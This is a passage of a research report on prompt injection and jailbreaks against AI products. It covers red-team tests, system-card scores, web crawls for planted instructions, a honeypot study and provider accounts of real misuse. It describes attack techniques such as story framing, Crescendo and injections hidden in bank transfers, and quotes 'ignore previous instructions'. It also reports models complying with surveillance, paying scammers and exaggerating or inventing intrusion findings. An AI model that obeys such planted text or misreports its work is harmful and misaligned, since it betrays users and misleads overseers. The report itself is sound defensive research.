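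Many injectors can also practise before they attack. Anyone can open an account with a popular assistant, send themselves planted messages and read the replies, as an attacker could have done at the bank that Blue41 tested. The victim's company would then see only one attempt in its logs, even if the attacker had made hundreds on their own account. The assistant's provider runs both accounts, so it has a much better chance of noticing the practice attempts.

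## Tests against deployed applications and agents

Testing a finished product accounts for its filters, limits, data and tools, but it is slow. Many products offer outsiders only a web page to type into, so testers can't easily run thousands of automated conversations. They also can't always tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack, which makes it hard to predict what will happen when the owner changes either one.

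### Seventeen chat products

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular chatbots and text generators by hand. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports the results as of November 2024 without naming the products.

The testers pursued eight goals. Five involved unsafe content, such as malware or advice on committing crimes, and three involved private data: the system prompt, the model's training data and personal information. They used six single-turn techniques and two multi-turn ones, Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge. In Bad Likert Judge, the model rates how harmful replies are and then writes examples to match the ratings. For each technique and goal, the testers wrote five prompts and sent each one to every product five times.

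| Goal | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Help with criminal activity | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| The system prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal information | About 0% | 0% |

Multi-turn attacks produced unsafe content about 20 percentage points more often than single-turn attacks, but the comparison favours the multi-turn attacks. As Unit 42 acknowledges, the testers picked the two multi-turn techniques they had found most effective and compared them with a wider range of single-turn ones. One of the six single-turn techniques, which has the model repeat a word thousands of times until it outputs training text, never produced unsafe content. Leaving it out raises the single-turn success rate for malware from 28% to 34%.

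The best single-turn technique, hiding the request in a story, also beat both multi-turn ones. It produced malware in 73.9% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for Bad Likert Judge and 52.5% for Crescendo. An attacker who knew which technique to use would have done better with one message than with a conversation. That knowledge goes out of date, though. "Do anything now", a once-famous prompt that tells the model to play a character without rules, worked in less than 10% of attempts.

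Averages across products can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The repeated-word technique obtained training data in 2.4% of attempts, or about ten out of 425. Only one product was vulnerable, so it must have leaked training data in about ten of its 25 attempts. That rate of about 40% is a concern for the product's owner, although the leaked text that the testers traced came from a public web page.

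### Why the goal decides the strategy

The results make sense given the different obstacles the attacker faces. A model that refuses to write malware is often able to write it, so the attacker only has to overcome the refusal, and a conversation offers many ways to do that. But a model can't reveal a customer's address if it has never had access to it, however long the conversation.

The system prompt is a different case because the model has the text in its context. A direct order to ignore its instructions and print them worked in 9.9% of attempts, while Crescendo never worked. Crescendo may have failed because the harmless early replies it builds on contain none of the hidden text, but Unit 42 didn't test that explanation.

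Attackers on the imaginary shop would use different methods, and multi-turn success rates are a good guide only to the bored customer who wants an embarrassing screenshot. That customer can chat all evening and needs to succeed only once. A thief who wants order records has little use for a long conversation unless the chatbot can reach the database, and if it can, the simplest first attempt is to ask for someone else's order. A fraudster who wants to deceive other customers isn't part of their conversations, so they need to plant text where the customers' assistant will read it.

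### A two-cent transfer, step by step

Blue41 demonstrated the fraudster's method against the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attack requires a sequence of events, and the bank could have stopped it at several points.

| What has to happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends the customer €0.02, with instructions in the description | A filter on descriptions |
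| The customer asks the assistant about recent transactions | Nothing, since this is normal use |
| The application passes the description to the model | Leaving out fields that the question doesn't require |
| The model follows the instructions | A clear separation between data and instructions |
| The app shows the customer a false request to confirm their identity | Limits on links, and checks on the assistant's replies |
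| The customer does what the message asks | The customer's own suspicion |

The attacker needed little more than an account from which to send money and the details of the customer's account. They didn't have to infect the customer's phone or contact them in any other way. The assistant in the demonstration only produced text, so the customer would have lost nothing unless they fell for the false message. If the assistant had been able to make payments without asking the customer, an attacker might not have needed to deceive anyone.

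The small sum suggests a cheap attack, but its profitability depends on the whole chain. If an attacker sends N transfers, the expected number of victims is

N · a · f · c

where a is the share of recipients who ask about their transactions while the transfer is recent enough to appear, f is the share of those cases in which the model follows the instructions, and c is the share of customers who then comply. Blue41 published no estimates of these shares. Suppose they are 5%, 50% and 10%. Ten thousand transfers would then cost €200 and produce 25 victims. If limits on links cut compliance to 1%, the same campaign would produce two or three. Thousands of two-cent payments with odd descriptions would also stand out in the bank's records, along with the name on the sending account, so the attacker would probably need a stolen or borrowed one.

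Vissers and Van hamme discussed several fixes with bunq, including passing fewer untrusted fields to the model, restricting outbound links and watching for unusual replies. They don't specify which ones the bank adopted. They also conclude that filters alone aren't enough. Their company sells security for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence supports it in this case, since the injection got past bunq's filter.

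### Assistants that read email, code and web pages

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as data theft with no user interaction. The victim only had to use Copilot for ordinary work, so that it would retrieve the attacker's email, and did not have to be deceived. An office assistant is a more attractive target than a read-only banking assistant because it can read confidential documents and, if the attacker finds a way to get data out, the theft needs no further help from the victim.

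Coding agents face a similar problem. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing code and tasks, could steer an agent into accessing sensitive data. The agent acts with the developer's permissions, so it can reach anything the developer can. But the attacker must first get text into the project, which may be easy if the project is public. Getting text into a private project usually takes an insider, a contractor or a stolen account, and an attacker with that access may have simpler ways to steal the data.

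Some attacks on AI products don't involve fooling the model. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude's extension waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click came from a person, and six lines of code were enough to fake one. The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant would then read their data silently.

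Asking the user first helps, though how much depends on the model and the action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without instructions on when to get approval, and in 7.4% with them. Its rate of leaking data fell less, from 14.1% to 8.8%. The newer GPT-6 Astra leaked data in about 4% of tests with or without those instructions. Confirmation seems to work best for actions with obvious consequences, such as payments, while a leak can happen in a step that looks routine.

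Microsoft's red team drew a similar lesson from testing more than 100 of the company's own products. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) advises testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, and then work back to the attacks that could cause harm. The team found that simple methods often work as well as gradient-based ones. In one video-processing product, an attacker could use a malicious video file to exploit outdated conventional software and reach Microsoft's internal resources. A test that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw. The lessons come from one company's products and don't include success rates, so they are more useful for planning a test than for estimating risk.

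### Public competitions

Competitions let thousands of people attack the same systems, which produces more varied attacks than a small team could invent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a contest in which entrants made 1.8 million attempts to inject instructions into 22 agents across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, made an agent break one of its rules. But in later tests, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

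Entrants in such contests have advantages that real attackers usually lack. They can see how the agent responds, nobody will ban or prosecute them, and they have a clear incentive to keep going. But a contest can't match the rewards of robbing a real company, so it may not attract the most determined attackers.

The security company Gray Swan runs the IPI Arena, a contest for indirect prompt injection, and developers now reuse its attacks to test new models. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 rounds, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks aimed at harms such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. An attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

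Entrants wrote these attacks months before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to it. The result is a reasonable guide to how Astra would fare against attackers who copy what has worked elsewhere, but not against those who adapt their attacks to it.

### Reading the system cards

The Gray Swan result comes from Astra's system card, the developer's report on the model's safety tests. System cards have become the main source of figures on prompt injection, but the figures depend heavily on the test. The table compares the same two OpenAI models on four tests, three from the Astra card and one from a security vendor.

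| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker | Attempts that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's contest attacks | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach | Successful attacks during office tasks | 33.3% | 7.6% |
| Planted message board | Tests in which the model follows planted instructions | 52% | 0% |

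Astra did better in every test, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is much less certain. The attack success rate fell 18-fold with OpenAI's own attacker, but only about threefold with Gray Swan's attacks and slightly more than fourfold in FrontierBreach.

The larger figure may partly reflect training, because OpenAI trained Astra against the same automated attacker that it used in the internal test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces this attacker, a model trained to find weaknesses so that the company could fix them. Training against one attacker may protect a model less well against others, but it does reduce known weaknesses. According to The Hacker News (2026), an early version of GPT-Red found a new type of direct injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

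A model's resistance to attack can vary greatly with the setting. In one OpenAI test, the models had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a stored copy of a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. The designers repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions about half the time, although it resisted the automated attacker in more than 96% of attempts. A company whose agents read forums or shared message boards can't assume that the average score applies to those agents.

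Each score also applies only to the model tested, not to its product family. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, Astra's sibling, resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in OpenAI's test, compared with Astra's 99.79%, so attacks succeeded almost 14 times as often against Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages measure success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

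Anthropic's tests use a stronger attacker. For Claude Opus 4.8, it tested four kinds of product against an adaptive attacker, then paid people to try to break the model during a one-week bug bounty. The 31.5% success rate against the model in a browser came from 129 browser environments. VentureBeat contrasts this rate with the single robustness score of 0.963 that OpenAI had published for an earlier model. That score covered known attacks on one kind of product. The difference in attackers could explain the entire gap between the two figures, so they don't show that Anthropic's model was about eight times as easy to hijack. Anthropic also reported that its coding results were worse than its previous model's, which makes its disclosures more credible.

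Newer versions aren't always harder to attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how readily both models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A model that has become worse at resisting jailbreaks hasn't necessarily become worse at resisting injections, but the decline shows that a company can't assume its old test results apply to an updated model.

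### A vendor's comparison of current models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is one of the few tests that put models from different companies under the same rules. It takes realistic office tasks from the GDPval benchmark and adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort.

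Among the newest models, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, but 91.4% against Grok 4.5. A gap that wide would matter to any company choosing a model for an agent that reads outside material. Here too, some updates made models more vulnerable. The rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

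The order of the leading models is less reliable. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which would mean five successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon and nine against Argon. The margins of error for Argon, Astra and Fable also overlap.

PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. It therefore benefits from finding attacks that work, and a benchmark built from such attacks will give higher rates than a random sample of malicious emails would. This bias affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between models, unless PromptArmor developed its attacks on only some of the models. Gray Swan's results for the two OpenAI models agree with PromptArmor's, which is some reassurance.

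### From a demonstrated path to a real attacker

A demonstration proves that an attacker, using means available to them, can cause an outcome the owner wants to prevent. One success is enough to prove this, so it doesn't matter that Blue41 tested a single bank or that the testers were experts. The test showed that an attacker can use a payment description to make a bank's AI system say something the attacker chose.

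A successful test proves that an attack works only against the version and settings that the testers attacked. Bunq's customers no longer face the attack in the form that Blue41 demonstrated, but another bank's customers might, if its assistant also reads payment descriptions. A failed test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a particular team didn't find a working attack with the time and methods it had. Changing the method can change the result completely, as Unit 42's storytelling prompts showed.

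A demonstration also doesn't show that criminals use the attack it demonstrates. Microsoft said it knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak, even though the flaw was serious and the product had a huge number of users. Criminals may do just as well with an ordinary phishing email. Publishing an attack can save them the work of discovering it, but publication usually comes after the owner has fixed the flaw. Finding out whether anyone is trying these attacks requires looking for real attempts, such as instructions planted on live websites, and separating them from the demonstrations that also appear in incident records.

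A defender doesn't always need to wait for that evidence. If the assistant can answer most questions without payment descriptions, the bank loses almost nothing by removing them, and the demonstration alone is reason enough to do so. Requiring human approval for every message the assistant sends would be far more expensive, so the bank would first want to know how often anyone attempts the attack and how much a successful one costs.

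## Attack attempts observed on the open internet

Several teams have searched public web pages for instructions planted for AI systems, and another team set up decoy servers and recorded what strangers sent to them. Researchers outside a bank can't search its payment descriptions in the same way, so they can't count how many contain such instructions.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

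Most of the 27,860 matches were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked them by hand, keeping only the 12,075 that served as instructions to a machine. The team found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387 on 11,722 pages.

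Only the Common Crawl figures show how common injections are, because the team queried the other two services specifically for matching pages. In Common Crawl, 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000, carried an injection. An agent that opened archived pages at random would encounter an injection about once every 124,000 pages. But agents don't browse at random, and an attacker can design a page to rank highly in the searches an agent is likely to make.

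Site operators wrote 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in user posts on 81 hosts. These are a particular concern for a company that restricts its agent to reputable sites, because a stranger can post on a site the company trusts.

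The wording of the injections was repetitive. The team sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of those covered 95% of cases. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the full collection, almost always on only one page per host. That looks more like one operator or a shared piece of software than a thousand people acting independently, so the number of hosts probably overstates the number of people involved.

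### What the planted instructions are for

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't use this page for training |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a telltale phrase in the job application |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
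| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 | Give only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because some injections have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it is probably defensive too. The host counts for disruption and protection add up to 3,659, but there are only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them had both. One text in the collection tells the AI to return random numbers, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author evidently wanted to make the site useless to scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk), not to rob the people who use AI assistants. The text can still cause an honest user's assistant to produce a garbled summary.

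Seriously harmful instructions were rare. Destructive commands, such as those to delete files or databases, accounted for 157 injections on 24 hosts. Attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of the total.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. More than half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Browsers don't display headers, and a model reads them only if the surrounding software passes them on, so many of these instructions never reach a model. Of the Common Crawl pages for which the team found an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

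### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether these instructions work. They picked 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| Format | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
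|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed injections most often, at a rate of 8%. Plain text was probably the worst format because removing the page's structure also removes the evidence that an instruction was hidden. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed injections in only five of 800 trials across all formats. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that defenders treat invisible text as a warning sign.

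The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some of these inputs were too long for the model, which made the trials fail. Excluding the failed trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%. These rates may still be too low, because the small models were the most likely both to fail and to obey.

The test provides little evidence about harm because the models had no tools, and switching to German in response to an instruction on the page counted as a successful attack. In six trials, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the answer doesn't prove that the attack failed.

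### Crude attempts and a few skilled ones

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Google searched for well-known phrases, sorted the matches by intent with its Gemini model, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and requests that AI systems stay away. One page was set up to lure AI systems to a second page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete users' files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Almost nobody had copied the advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

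Both searches began with familiar phrases, so they were bound to find mostly crude attempts. An attacker who avoids those phrases is likely to be more skilled and less likely to appear in the results.

Google also reported that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Common Crawl's monthly snapshots range from two to three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

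Security companies have described individual pages in more detail. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten that Forcepoint found by April 2026. One hid a PayPal link with instructions to send $5,000, and another directed AI systems to a Stripe donation page. A third contained instructions for a coding assistant to delete what appears to be a backup directory. Others were less serious, such as a request for a poem about corn.

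Sewani takes the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found much more reuse of wording but no evidence of coordination, and people can easily copy a famous phrase from each other. Some of Sewani's labels seem too severe. Sewani classes one page as an attempt to steal an API key (a password that programs use), but the same text tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the hidden answer that players look for, so the page's author may have been protecting a puzzle.

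Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes the most elaborate page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The attackers hid text, replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, repeated commands in several languages and delayed some commands until a first security scan would have finished. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad reviewer.

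A fraudulent advertiser has a plausible reason to attack the reviewer, because the advertiser can't make any money without getting past it. The advertiser can also see whether the advertisement runs and may be able to resubmit it after a rejection.

### Asking for three dollars instead of five thousand

The payment scam described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, uses simpler hiding methods but has a better plan for getting paid. The attackers built a website for a fake Python library (a package of reusable code) and filled it with keywords to push it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell any visiting AI agent that it needs a $3 licence key to fix an error, and where to send the money. An agent helping a programmer might take this for a normal part of the job. Human visitors see the same demand.

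Zscaler linked the attackers to ten GitHub repositories, each leading to a similar website. One of these websites, which tries to sell running shoes to agents, is also in Unit 42's March report. The $5,000 PayPal page is in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's reports. Adding up the companies' findings would therefore count some attackers twice.

A Zscaler director told SC Media (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*) that the attackers may be keeping the sums small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. But small sums mean they need many victims. Zscaler gave 26 models a payment tool with no spending limit in a sandbox, a sealed test environment with no real money, and four paid. If real agents paid at the same rate, about 6,500 would have to read the page for the attackers to collect $3,000.

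There is no evidence that the attackers have collected anything from agents. Their cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media notes that none matched the amount the website requested. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions "financial losses" in an AI-written summary, but Zscaler's report doesn't support that. Zscaler also overstates its sandbox results by calling them "measurable real-world impact".

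In a second campaign, attackers imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and planted hidden text describing their copy as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the copy as genuine when Zscaler also showed them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when shown it alongside other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown the copy alone. A company can make this attack much harder by giving its agent the correct addresses of the sites it relies on.

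The most elaborate page was also one of the earliest, so these cases don't show a steady rise in technical skill. In the July scam, though, the attackers considered what an agent can pay and what would seem normal to it. Zscaler recommends human approval for every payment. This would stop most of these thefts if the person approving a $3 licence fee checks whether the library is real.

### A decoy model server

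Some attackers look for AI systems they can reach directly. Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models on one's own hardware, doesn't require a password by default. The search engine Shodan lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet can contact. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot, a decoy that records what strangers do to it, and made it look like one of these servers.

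The team ran four decoys for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were with a commercial hosting company and two were on a university network. None used a real model. At each location, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other could also do simple sums, repeat words and keep track of earlier requests.

The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models. Most of the activity was automated, and some came from legitimate services that map the internet, including Shodan. A few addresses dominated the totals, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how many people were interested. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while the typical address sent two or three to each decoy it contacted.

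Another 56,063 requests contained text for the supposed model to process. More than half of these were arithmetic problems, such as seven times eight, probably to check that a working model was there. Others were attempts to extract the system prompt, passwords or earlier conversations. Only 19 were for plainly harmful content, such as a drug recipe. By contrast, 501 requests were attempts to download models with their refusals removed, which do not need to be jailbroken.

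Several attacks used conventional methods against the server. Attackers put file paths where a model's name should go to try to read cloud passwords and private keys. They also tried to run cryptocurrency miners on the machine and, in 27 requests, to add a message asking for Bitcoin to a model's settings. Elzer and colleagues recorded these attempts but could not tell whether they would have worked on a real server.

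The quietest decoy received about 240 requests a day and the busiest received 1,860. Elzer and colleagues cite another honeypot, HIVE-AI, which imitated five AI services and recorded about 830 attack requests a day over 20 days. Anyone who leaves such a server open should therefore expect strangers to find it. If the imaginary shop rents its model from a provider, it has no such server to expose. If it runs the model itself, it can block nearly all of this traffic by accepting connections only from its own systems.

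The decoys provide little evidence about multi-turn jailbreaks. In 144 requests, somebody asked the model to remember a word or tested whether it had, and a few long prompts gave it a persona. But a decoy that mostly returns fixed replies can't sustain a conversation, so an attacker who wanted one would have left. The team also saw no indirect injections, which is unsurprising because the decoys didn't read web pages or email.

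### Where these methods can't look

Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawling, so it contains little social media. Google says that people have seen injections on social media and plans a separate study. Common Crawl also contains no private email or documents. These may matter more to a company than web pages do, because an attacker can send them to a chosen victim. Only the companies that store these messages and documents can search them for attacks.

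Keyword searches also miss new phrasings, most languages other than English, and instructions inside images. The bank transfer that Blue41 used looked like an ordinary payment description, so Khodayari's list of phrases might well have missed it. The count of 15,387 is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the true number is.

Targeted attacks are even harder to find, because a website can show a harmless page to a crawler and a malicious one to a particular company's agent. Honeypots mostly attract people who scan the whole internet rather than attackers who want one company's customer records.

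Security companies can see some attacks that public archives miss, but their samples depend on which pages their products inspect. Unit 42 classified 14.2% of the aims it detected as data destruction, while destructive and similar commands made up only about 1% of the injections in Khodayari's data. These companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have more reason to publicize a $5,000 theft attempt than an injection that asks for a poem about corn.

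These methods also don't capture what people type into commercial chatbots, where many jailbreaks take place. As a result, the methods can't show whether real attackers use single prompts or long conversations, or how many times they try before giving up. The companies that run the chatbots have records of these conversations.

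## What model providers report about real attackers

Security companies often say that real attackers work over many turns, and Conley and Chang made this claim when they presented Cisco's multi-turn tests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can check the claim against real conversations, and all three publish reports about attackers whose accounts they have shut down.

A long conversation isn't necessarily a multi-turn attack. Writing malware with a coding assistant can take hundreds of messages simply because software takes a long time to write. Defenders need to know whether the earlier messages help the attacker get replies that the model would otherwise refuse, and the reports often leave that unclear.

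### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows six that differ in how the attackers got help from the company's model, Claude.

| Attacker | Goal | How they got help | Accounts | How Anthropic found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Spy on people in Iran | Split the work into harmless-looking web development tasks | Free accounts in 16 organisations | Not stated |
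| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Write guidance software for rockets and missiles | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Not stated | Internal investigation |
| Chinese police and state security staff | Monitor dissidents and people likely to file complaints | Asked again after a refusal, or met no refusal | Three | Not stated |
| Operator linked to a Turkish technology company | Sell an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia | Negotiated milder wording after refusals | One | Internal detection |
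| Chinese app studio | Pass off AI personas as real people on dating apps | Wrote instructions that looked like ordinary role-play | Many, number not stated | Not stated |
| Fake-news producer in Bangladesh | Mislead rural supporters of a political party | Ran a script that requested stories in fixed batches | 29 | Internal investigation |

The Iranian case is the best evidence that splitting a task helps real attackers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer later split the work across smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions. The later requests also looked more innocent, so the wording may have helped the developer as much as the splitting did.

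The weapons engineers also got some requests through, although Anthropic's safeguards blocked many. They ran several copies of Claude at once and had one write code, another do research and a third review the code. They test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed, and they returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to write a weekly report on people the authorities wanted to suppress, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. Anthropic doesn't say how many more prompts this took or how the prompts changed. In another of the linked cases, Claude complied over many sessions, so the user needed no special strategy.

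The dating apps show why counting turns can mislead. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, to at least 25,000 users. The conversations could be long, but Claude was talking to the victims rather than the attacker. The studio had given its instructions beforehand, in the system prompt. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, and nothing in any one exchange revealed the fraud.

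Some attackers respond to a refusal by switching to another model. One platform gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Laboratory tests usually measure how often an attacker beats one chosen model, so they don't account for switching, which may take less effort than a jailbreak.

Anthropic describes the six operators mostly as splitting up requests, rewording them and hiding their purpose. It doesn't describe any of them as gradually steering a single conversation, the way the Crescendo attack does.

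### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case of task splitting is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

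The operators chose the targets and left most of the remaining work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They built a program around it that divided each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked. The program kept track of the overall attack and combined results from many sessions, so Claude could do each task without being told what the attack was for.

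To justify their requests, the operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping to test defences, according to the full report. Anthropic says in a shorter announcement with the same title that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Both accounts may be true, but Anthropic hasn't published the prompts.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to exploit a weakness and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.

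Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This suggests that monitoring over time caught what checks on individual requests had missed, though too late to prevent some of the intrusions.

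The campaign is good evidence that real attackers split their work over long periods, but weak evidence that they overcome a model's refusals gradually within a conversation. The group moved from scanning systems from outside to accessing internal databases, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its requests escalated within a conversation, how often Claude refused or how many accounts the group used. The group also claimed to be testing defences, but it could have made that claim in a single message.

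### An excuse that worked more than once

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker who adapted to a refusal. The attacker, whom Google links to China, asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the real system.

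The attacker found this excuse on a second attempt, after a refusal, and then began many other requests with a sentence about a contest, including requests for help with phishing. Google doesn't say whether the later requests came in new conversations. If they did, the attacker used a multi-turn attack once and single-turn attacks after that.

Muddy Water, an Iranian state-sponsored group, also had requests refused while developing malware. Its members claimed to be finishing a university project or writing a paper on security. Such claims are hard to block because they are often true. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the contest questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them.

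The Iranian group exposed itself through a different mistake, asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. This helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Some attackers care less about getting a forbidden answer than about collecting millions of ordinary ones to train their own models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Anthropic says seven Chinese AI companies have covertly done this with Claude, and gives figures for five of them.

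| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

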